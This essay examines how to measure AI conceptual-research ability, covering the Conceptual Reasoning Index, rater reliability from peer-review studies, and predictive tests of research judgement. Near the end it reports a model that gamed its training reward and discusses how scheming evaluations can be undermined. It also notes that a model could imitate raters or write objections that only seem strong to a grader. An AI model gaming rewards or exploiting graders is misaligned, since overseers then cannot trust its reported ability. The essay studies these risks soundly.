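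The hardest part would be recording what happened to the work afterwards. Researchers could return to each argument after six months and note whether they still accepted it, whether a colleague had found a mistake, and whether it had changed a decision. Other experts could judge the finished work without knowing how much AI had contributed. Both methods would be more informative than the researcher's impression on the day of the work, though neither would prove that an argument was right.

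OpenAI's September report does not contain such a record. Its six phases group tasks by project stage and do not separate conceptual from empirical work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. An organization that does conceptual research could adapt the first measure, but it would need a rule for deciding who had led a piece of work. A transcript shows who first wrote down an argument, but not whether the AI had the idea or the researcher's question had already contained most of it.

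METR's pilot would be easier to adapt in one respect, because all the researchers could work on the same conceptual question, some with an older model and some with a newer one. METR could compare the two groups by timing a script, but comparing arguments would require experts to grade drafts from different points in the eight hours. The measured speed-up would then depend on whether the experts agreed about which drafts were better.

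## Tests of conceptual reasoning

The few benchmarks of conceptual ability also depend on whether experts agree about which arguments are good. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released the most developed one, the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), with Anthropic in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues built it because they think developers need to measure how well models reason about conceptual questions before they can improve that reasoning.

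The index is a weighted average of three benchmarks. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) makes up 60% of it and tests whether a model judges arguments the way experts do. The Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains (ACCoRD) makes up 20% and tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other. The remaining 20% is the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice.

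### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can mark an AI right or wrong on whether humans have free will, because nobody knows the answer. LMCA avoids this problem by using questions about how good a particular argument is. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) claim in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can judge this with less controversy, especially when they know what the argument is responding to. For example, suppose someone defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, but only for cases where the total is finite. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the total is infinite then has almost no force, and both supporters and opponents can see this. As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates but often agree about which arguments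 in them are important.

LMCA contains 560 positions, texts that make a claim or argument, and 1,461 objections to them. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 version, which had 951 objections, many positions came from books, blogs and student essays, and AI models had written about half of the objections. The researchers included some of these because AI judges found them difficult. They generated many objections, had their best AI judges rate them, and picked some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly.

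Experts then score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The two most important are centrality, how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength, how far the objection refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. For example, suppose a position offers two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either one would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. If one of the reasons were false, this would fall by a third, to 50%, so an objection to that reason has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection only half refutes the reason, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6.

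Under the rubric, an appeal to authority, such as the fact that most philosophers reject a view, earns nothing for strength. An objection earns little if anyone who held the position would obviously have thought of it already. If a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the objection does worst.

### The "Aunt Dahlia" argument

One position in the dataset offers a supposed counterexample to the is-ought gap, the principle that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. This conclusion follows, and both premises look factual, since one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

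The premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief describes only what she thinks. Someone who rejects morality altogether could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that a friend believes in God. The objection that the premise already contains an "ought" is therefore mistaken.

A better objection targets the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to mean that whenever she believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument did not start from purely factual premises. Three raters gave this objection overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

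The same raters gave the mistaken objection almost nothing. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9:

| Dimension | What it measures | The three raters | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
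| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 noted that the premise describes a belief, which should have led it to the right answer, but it then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what the belief is about. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples beforehand made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

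One of the two error measures in the 2025 paper shows how large this mistake was. It adds up the differences between two sets of ratings:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the difference on that item. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the mistaken objection 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Opus 4's error against her ratings is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, while the other two raters' errors are 0.02 and 0.045. Opus 4's average error over the whole dataset was 0.242, so most of its judgments were much closer to hers than this one.

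The 2025 paper also compared models with and without "thinking", a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and found little difference. For this comparison, it measured how often a model put two objections in the wrong order, giving more weight to a mistake when the human scores were further apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model, had an error of 0.080. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and such differences were generally within the noise.

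Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, their result is some of the most direct evidence for a gap in ability, because the training behind rapid progress on checkable tasks did little to improve how models judge arguments. But their prompt told every model to think step by step, so the models without the thinking mode also reasoned before answering. The models are also old, and later training may carry over better.

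### Mostly one person's judgement

Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 objections. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 objections, more than half, have only one. A model's score on these depends on how closely it agrees with one person. Having more people rate each objection would take many hours, because even a short position and objection take 5 to 15 minutes to rate. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take more than 350 hours.

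The researchers catch mistakes in two main ways. When experts give the same objection very different scores, they discuss it, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a new rating with an explanation. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the best AI judges. This could slightly inflate the models' scores, because it corrects her mistakes where the models disagreed with her but not any mistakes the models shared.

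To measure how much experts agree, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were supposed to change a rating only if they learned something new about the argument, not just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Many arose because raters interpreted a text differently or had different standards for how much detail an objection needs. In one case, raters with opposite views about an objection's conclusion largely agreed about how strong the objection was, which is what LMCA's approach requires.

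One of the three large disagreements that remained was about the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. An objection to this claim compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that neither is free to walk. Cooper gave the objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed mainly about how intuitive the comparison was. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that gave this objection 0.73 would have looked badly wrong, even though it agreed with three of the four experts.

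Another dispute concerned a proposal to mix ethnic groups by relocating households. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave this objection overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, and they disagreed about whether someone who proposed forced relocation would already have considered it.

Asking about arguments therefore makes ratings less subjective, but some subjectivity remains. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused far more trouble than differences over conclusions, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters helped create the dataset, so it is unclear how well philosophers outside the group would agree with them.

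### How noisy ratings limit a perfect judge

A model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human ratings, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Because the score is a correlation, being uniformly generous or harsh doesn't lower it.

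Other measures can reward a model for hedging. Suppose human ratings are always 0 or 1, and a model correctly predicts 80% of them. If it answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1, the error falls to 0.16, although the model is no better at predicting which rating humans gave. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every objection the dataset's average score.

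Even a perfect judge would not score 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings contain random errors that no judge could predict. The standard way to calculate this limit is to treat each rating as an objection's true quality plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to the quality, the correlation between the true qualities and the ratings is

ceiling = (spread of true quality) / √(spread of true quality² + spread of noise²)

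where "spread" means the standard deviation. If the true qualities have a spread of 0.32 and the noise has a spread of 0.20, the ceiling is 0.32 / √(0.32² + 0.20²), or about 0.85. This is the ceiling that Cooper and colleagues estimate for LMCA from how closely experts agree.

The noise lowers agreement between two human raters more than agreement between a model and one rater, because both human ratings contain it. Two raters with this much independent noise would have a correlation of 0.85², or about 0.72. The ceiling is therefore the square root of the correlation between raters, and a model could legitimately agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does. Averaging two such ratings for every objection would raise the ceiling from 0.85 to about 0.92.

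The 2025 paper estimates the ceiling differently, by treating the raters' average after discussion as the truth and measuring how far Cooper's own ratings were from it. A perfect judge would then have an average error of 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against her double-checked ratings. GPT-5's error against her first ratings was 0.206. These figures support the same reasoning, since even a perfect judge has some error, and more careful ratings reduce it. But they can't confirm the 0.85 figure, because a correlation also depends on how much the objections vary in quality. If the true qualities in the example above varied half as much, the same noise would lower the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.62.

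Both estimates depend on the raters' errors being largely independent. Raters who share assumptions may make the same mistakes, which would make their ratings look more accurate than they are. The true ceiling for someone who judged every argument correctly would then be lower than 85. A model could also score above 85 by learning the raters' personal tendencies, because the ceiling is the estimated score of an ideal judge, not the highest possible score. A score of 90 would therefore be a reason to suspect imitation and would not show that the model was better than the experts.

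### Shortcuts and private data

A model might also do well on LMCA by recognizing who wrote an objection. Cooper and colleagues warn that the AI-written objections are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. They suspect a model could exploit these differences quite easily.

Suppose AI models wrote half of the objections, with an average score of 0.15, and people wrote the other half, with an average of 0.45. If the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.35, a judge that only recognized whether an AI or a person wrote each objection would have a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, or an LMCA score of 43, without evaluating any arguments. Except in some early ratings, the human raters could not see the source of an objection, but they could often tell when an AI had written it, so their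 scores may reflect some of the same clues.

To better estimate how much of a model's score comes from understanding arguments, the researchers could report how well a simple program scores using only features of style, such as length. They could also compare models on objections from only one kind of source.

LMCA is not public, although people can request access from Redwood. Keeping it private makes models less likely to have seen the ratings in training, but it also makes the ratings harder for outsiders to check. Outside checks matter more here than for a mathematics test, where anyone can work out whether an answer is right. They would be especially useful because two of the researchers behind the index work at Anthropic, whose model has the highest score.

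### Consistent answers

ACCoRD tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other, which a program can check even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, one copy of a model might estimate a 20% chance that some current AI systems are conscious, while another copy, which can't see that answer, estimates a 30% chance that some current AI systems are conscious and that deleting them would be wrong. The two claims together can't be more likely than one of them alone, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong, whatever the truth about AI consciousness.

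The dataset contains almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all about probabilities or preferences. A constraint on preferences might require that a model prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. An AI wrote the constraints and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count toward the index.

Cooper and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers on a topic are a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about it by default. However, consistent answers do not show that the reasoning is good. A model that put the probability of every claim at 50% would pass the test in the example above while showing no understanding of consciousness, as would a person with a coherent but absurd view of the world. ACCoRD is therefore better at exposing bad reasoning than at identifying good reasoning. One advantage it has over LMCA is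 that its scores do not depend on whether the raters are good philosophers.

### Decision theory with right answers

DTBench is about situations in which someone can predict an agent's behavior or in which the agent interacts with copies of itself. AI systems could face such situations more often than people, since developers can run many copies of the same model. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the person to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects them to take both.

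Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. The expected value is then $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so this theory recommends taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is correct, but there is no reasonable dispute about what each one recommends here.

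DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which count toward the index, and another 130 about models' attitudes, such as whether they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper independently checked them. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%. Claude Fable 5 scores 98%, missing about eight questions.

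This result provides little evidence about the gap in conceptual research, because DTBench is a checkable task on a philosophical subject. It does suggest that the subject is not what makes conceptual work hard for AI, since models can follow unusual reasoning about predictors and copies when the question has a definite answer. The scored questions leave out the part that philosophers find hard, such as deciding whether a theory's strange recommendation is a reason to reject it.

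### The combined score

Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest score a perfect reasoner could expect on the whole index is about 91:

| Benchmark | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Index | 100% | | 91 |

As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1, about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. A score of 0 on the index means random guessing, so if the scale is linear, 98% on DTBench becomes (98 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 97. If Opus 5 does about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, nearly all of the 17-point gap must come from LMCA and ACCoRD.

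The total also depends on the weights, which the researchers say they may change. For example, a hypothetical model that scored 67 on LMCA, 70 on ACCoRD and 97 on DTBench would get 0.6 × 67 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 97 = 73.6. With equal weights, it would get 78, mostly because DTBench would count for more. The separate benchmark scores are therefore more informative than the total.

Fable 5 is Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, but it scored below Opus 5 on the index. This comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 refused some questions and the researchers used Opus 5's answers instead. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also lead their companies' models on other benchmarks but not on the index. These results are weak evidence that the index measures something other than general ability. In the 2025 paper, by contrast, rankings on LMCA closely matched the models' general reputation.

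Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing, while METR's time horizons for software tasks have grown exponentially. The index has a maximum score of 100, so its scores can't keep doubling as time horizons can. Because neither unit can be converted into the other, comparing the two trends can't establish whether the gap between conceptual reasoning and software skills is growing.

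Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027 if the trend continues. They are very uncertain about ACCoRD. Saturation would mean that the best models agree with these raters on objections of this kind about as well as a perfect judge is likely to. Even then, AI could still be below expert level at conceptual research, most of which involves other skills.

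### Models compared with people

METR has started to use LMCA to evaluate new models. It was one of five tests METR ran on Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026), and METR also ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1. In a broader METR study by Kinniment and colleagues in November, models rated philosophical arguments and performed worse than humans, according to Newsroom America. The arguments were presumably from LMCA.

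The 2025 paper suggests how large such a shortfall might be. On 209 objections that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's average error against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts, on smaller sets, had errors of 0.151 and 0.159, compared with 0.211 and 0.204 for GPT-5. The experts' errors were about a fifth to a third smaller than GPT-5's. Cooper and colleagues concluded at the time that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

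These experts had helped build the dataset and had discussed difficult cases with Cooper, so they knew how she applied the rubric. A professional philosopher who had only read the rubric might agree with her less than the best models do. Choosing objections that AI judges found difficult also favors people, because nobody chose objections that the experts found difficult. But models may benefit more than people from stylistic clues. LMCA is therefore better for comparing models with each other than for deciding whether AI has reached human level.

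The comparison still suggests that models judge philosophical arguments less well than specialists do, and that their weakness at conceptual work is not only a lack of practice at longer projects. Judging a short objection requires no planning and very little memory, so if models do worse than specialists at it, some of that weakness is in their reasoning.

### Judging without producing

The index doesn't test whether a model can come up with a good argument. LMCA's designers have a method for testing this, which they hope to add. One model writes a new objection to a position that already has several rated objections. A second model grades it using the rubric, with the existing objections and their human ratings as examples. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting grades as fairly accurate. However, the grades would reflect the second model's mistakes, and training a model to get high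 grades might teach it to write objections that only seem strong to the grader, like the one about Aunt Dahlia.

Good judgement alone would still be very useful, because models could then do philosophy using the strategy that worked for agents in RE-Bench. A model could write a hundred objections, and an AI judge could select the few worth reading.

The judge would have to be very accurate, because most of the objections would be bad. Suppose that 5 out of 100 are good, and that the judge recognizes 90% of the good ones but also accepts 10% of the bad ones. It would accept 4.5 good objections and 9.5 bad ones on average, so about two-thirds of those it accepted would be bad. Such a judge might still save a researcher time, since reading 14 objections is much quicker than reading 100. But it would not be accurate enough for an AI working alone, which would base its next steps on the bad objections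 too.

Some other tests grade a model's own reasoning. MoReBench, from 2025, gives models moral dilemmas and grades their reasoning against criteria written by experts, such as whether it identifies an important consideration or weighs a trade-off. This grading doesn't require deciding which choice is right, much as LMCA's doesn't require deciding which position is right. But like PaperBench's rubrics, the criteria give no credit for a good approach that the experts did not anticipate.

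None of these benchmarks includes a research project. Besides rating objections, a researcher has to decide whether a position is worth discussing, work out which objections matter most, and revise or abandon the position. Every argument in LMCA is against a position, so a model never has to weigh the case for a view against the case for its rivals. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. This is plausible, but a model could rate each objection accurately and still combine them badly, for example by counting five versions of the same objection as five separate reasons.

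## What it would take to validate a measure of conceptual research

Suppose a developer has experts grade AI-written essays on open questions in philosophy or alignment, and a new model scores higher than the last one. The new model may be better at conceptual research, but it's also possible that the graders happened to be generous, that the essays required only a few of the relevant skills, or that the model learned what graders like. Ruling out these other explanations takes several kinds of evidence.

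### How closely experts agree

The best evidence on agreement comes from the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. Both accepted 22 and rejected 101, so each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other did.

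The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for conceptual research if progress depends on recognizing a few outstanding ideas. In a survey that year, even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

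Studies of journal peer review have found similar results. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found that the average reliability of a single review was 0.34, which means that differences between manuscripts explained about a third of the variation in scores. For grant applications, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures between 0.17 and 0.37. It points out that some disagreement is legitimate, since reviewers with different expertise notice different things, but that too much disagreement makes a score useless whatever the reason.

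There is little comparable evidence on philosophy and alignment. Experts agree much more closely in LMCA, but they rate one short objection at a time with a detailed rubric. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) provides some indirect evidence from 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Reliability was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences, so a lack of experiments does not automatically make reviewers disagree more. But reliability also rises when proposals vary more in quality, and judging a research plan is different from judging whether an argument is right.

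### How many raters a stable score needs

Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. Suppose quality accounts for 30% of the variance in single ratings and noise for 70%. Averaging ten independent ratings leaves the quality part unchanged and divides the noise by ten, to 7%. Quality then accounts for 30/37, or 81%, of the variance in the averages. The Spearman-Brown formula generalizes this calculation:

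R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rating, equal to the correlation between two raters, *k* is the number of raters and *R* is the reliability of their average. If *r* is 0.3, the results are:

| Raters per essay | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 therefore takes about ten raters. If each needs an hour per essay, grading 100 essays takes 1,000 hours of expert time. But LMCA's estimated ceiling implies a correlation of about 0.72 between raters, in which case two raters are enough. Rating short objections instead of essays takes much less expert time, but leaves out more of the research.

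Like LMCA's ceiling, this calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on their number of references, and so would agree perfectly but still be wrong.

Discussion between raters can also make a score look more reliable than it is. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to the 2014 scores and estimated that, after correcting for each reviewer's harshness, about half of the variance came from quality that a paper's reviewers agreed on. If that were right, the averages of three reviewers should have correlated at 0.75 between the two committees. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of only 0.29 for a single review. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would have inflated the model's estimate of the variance due to quality.

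Correcting for harsh or generous raters would help only a little. In the 2014 scores, differences in harshness made up about 9% of the variance. In 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. They expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements.

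Reliability also depends on which essays are chosen. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) responds to a study that found no agreement between reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. Using data from a full range of proposals, it shows that an estimate of reliability based only on proposals of similar quality will often be zero. In the example above, if the variance in the essays' quality were a tenth as large, the reliability of a single rating would fall from 0.3 to 0.04, even though the raters were no worse. Testers could also make a score look reliable by including some terrible essays. They should therefore measure agreement on essays close to the level they care about, such as that of a working researcher.

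### What a rating of one argument leaves out

A philosopher may spend months choosing a question, looking for the consideration that settles it and abandoning failed approaches, but the finished argument shows little of this work. Testers could assess how well an AI chooses questions by giving it only a broad topic and having experts judge its question before they read its answer. To test whether it can find a decisive consideration, they could describe a debate as it stood before someone raised a point that changed many experts' minds, and see whether the AI raises that point or an equally good one.

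The ability to drop bad ideas is harder to test, because usually nobody finds out how a dropped idea would have turned out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) solved this problem for small experiments. Six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working both alone and as a team of agents. Each time, they proposed five experiments, forecast the results and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted all of the experiments, including those ranked last.

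AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents were less good at choosing among the experiments. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were also not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. Other AI models judged the value of the experiments, so the result depends partly on those models' preferences.

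In a conceptual version, an AI could outline and rank five lines of argument, and other people would then develop all five. This would take far more work than running small experiments, since each line could take a specialist days. A less laborious option, suggested by Bowkis and colleagues, is to take the notes and drafts of a completed research project and test how well an agent can continue it from some point in the middle, compared with people. Graders would have to credit good continuations that differ from what the original researchers did, since the researchers may not have made the best choice.

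### Checking judgement against later results

Testing predictive validity requires a later result to compare scores with, such as the outcome of an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and AI could predict which of two ideas would work better. Each question gives a research goal and describes two methods, and published results show which method won on more benchmarks. Leading models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper-search tool picked the better method in about 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen, it was right 63.6% of the time.

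The team also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority judged 48.9% of the pairs correctly, no better than a coin toss, compared with 64.4% for the AI system. This is a difference of only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the AI is better. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. Their votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but random votes would match it 69% of the time on average, because each vote helps decide the majority.

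Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs for *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. A small model that they trained to give only an answer was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When they trained it to explain its reasoning first, it was right 71.4% of the time. A laboratory deciding which experiment to run might reasonably prefer the more accurate model. In conceptual research, though, the reasons are most of what a researcher produces, so a correct prediction without them would be worth much less.

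Neither study shows that AI can judge conceptual work. Wen and colleagues removed papers without experiments, including those that aimed at "rethinking" a topic, and Mule and colleagues used pairs from benchmark leaderboards.

Other tests measure whether an AI can predict what researchers will do next, which it can do without running experiments. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with work published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas researchers later pursued. They often proposed the right tasks and methods but rarely the specific approach.

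A match can be a poor sign of quality. A vague proposal is easier to match than a precise one. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on a similar test but also made broader forecasts. They could not determine how much the breadth had raised its score. The method also rewards an AI for anticipating a fashionable mistake and gives it no credit for a good idea that nobody else had. This is a bigger problem in philosophy, where a fashion can last for decades without an experiment to end it.

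Citations have similar faults, but they allow a check on reviewers' judgement over several years. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted in 2014 after seven years had passed. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers that could be found, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at recognizing poor papers than good ones. Part of the difference could be due to accepted papers varying less in quality, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so if citations are a reasonable guide, the reviewers also made at least one large mistake.

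### Later checks on conceptual work

Some conceptual arguments eventually get a better check. Someone may find a counterexample that even the argument's supporters accept. New technology may make an idea testable, as happened with proposals for AI debate. Or someone may turn an informal argument into mathematics. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved versions of this claim for a standard mathematical model of decision-making. Their theorems cover most goals in a certain mathematical sense, but they don't establish whether developers would give an AI one of those goals, which remains a matter of judgement.

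Testers could collect arguments that were proved or refuted only after a model's training data ended, and ask the model which ones are sound and why. Few arguments would qualify, because a proof or refutation can take years and new models come out every few months. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, for which more results are available. This would show whether a method of measurement works, but it would leave the most capable models untested.

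The arguments that qualify would mostly be those that turned out to be precise enough to prove or refute, so a model might do well on them and badly on arguments that stay contested. They are still worth collecting, because if expert ratings failed to predict what happened even to these arguments, there would be little reason to trust the ratings on the rest.

### What happens when developers train on the score

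A score that works for comparing models can stop working once developers use it for training or selection. Even simple selection can make the score misleading. If someone picks the highest-rated of 100 essays, each with one rating of reliability 0.3, then on average only about 30% of the gap between its rating and the average rating reflects quality, and the rest is luck. Using more raters would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not help if the model had learned to write in a way that persuades all of them.

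A model can still game a task that has known answers. When Mule and colleagues first tried to train a model with rewards only for correct predictions, it found ways to get the reward without doing the task properly, and its explanations were incomplete. They had to show it examples of reasoning before training it with rewards.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is especially exposed to this problem, even where it consists of experiments. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks easily, such as recognizing a bus in a picture, even if they can't define exactly what makes it a bus. On "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", human judgement is systematically flawed.

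Writing the code for an honesty test is mostly a crisp task, but deciding what the result implies about a more capable model is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Choosing which lines of research to pursue and combining many results into an overall risk estimate are hard to supervise for the same reason. Agents that learn these tasks from human judgements will also learn the flaws in those judgements, so human reviewers will tend to miss the resulting errors.

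A safety assessment can go badly wrong because nobody notices that a study's conclusion is false, or that several sound studies share an assumption. For example, suppose that ten studies each halve the odds that an AI is scheming, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

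Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes AIs make to be harder to find. Copies of one model may all make the same error, and they can produce more studies than people have time to check. Some errors may also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

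In most fields, later work corrects mistakes like these. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, but they abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes after a company releases a dangerous system.

One reply is that people already evaluate conceptual work imperfectly, and that imperfect measures are still useful. The NeurIPS committees did better than chance, and their scores helped somewhat in identifying weak papers. Cooper and colleagues built their index for a similar reason. Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this reply. They list better measurement of hard-to-supervise tasks as a research direction, and think breaking a difficult judgement into parts is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the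 whole.

How accurate a measure needs to be depends on its use. A researcher who uses a noisy score to decide which AI-written objections to read loses a few minutes or one good idea when the score is wrong. But a mistake could be disastrous if a company uses the same score as evidence that an AI can be trusted to assess its successor. The reply is convincing for the first use but much weaker for the second.

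### A study that could test a score

One study could test most of these requirements together. Its organizers would choose 60 topics in philosophy and alignment. On each topic, a human specialist working without AI help and an AI would each choose an exact question, write an essay on it, and briefly describe the approaches they had dropped. For this first set, the AI would write only one essay per topic, so that nobody could pick its best attempt. To show how selection affects the score, the organizers would add a second set of 60 essays, for which the same AI would write 100 drafts on each topic and an AI judge would choose the best.

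Blinding the raters would take some effort, because Cooper and colleagues found that people could often recognize AI-written objections even when the source was hidden. An editor could rewrite all 180 essays in the same plain style and check with each writer that the argument had not changed. After scoring each essay, raters would guess whether a human or an AI wrote it. Lower scores for human essays that raters mistook for AI work would be evidence of bias.

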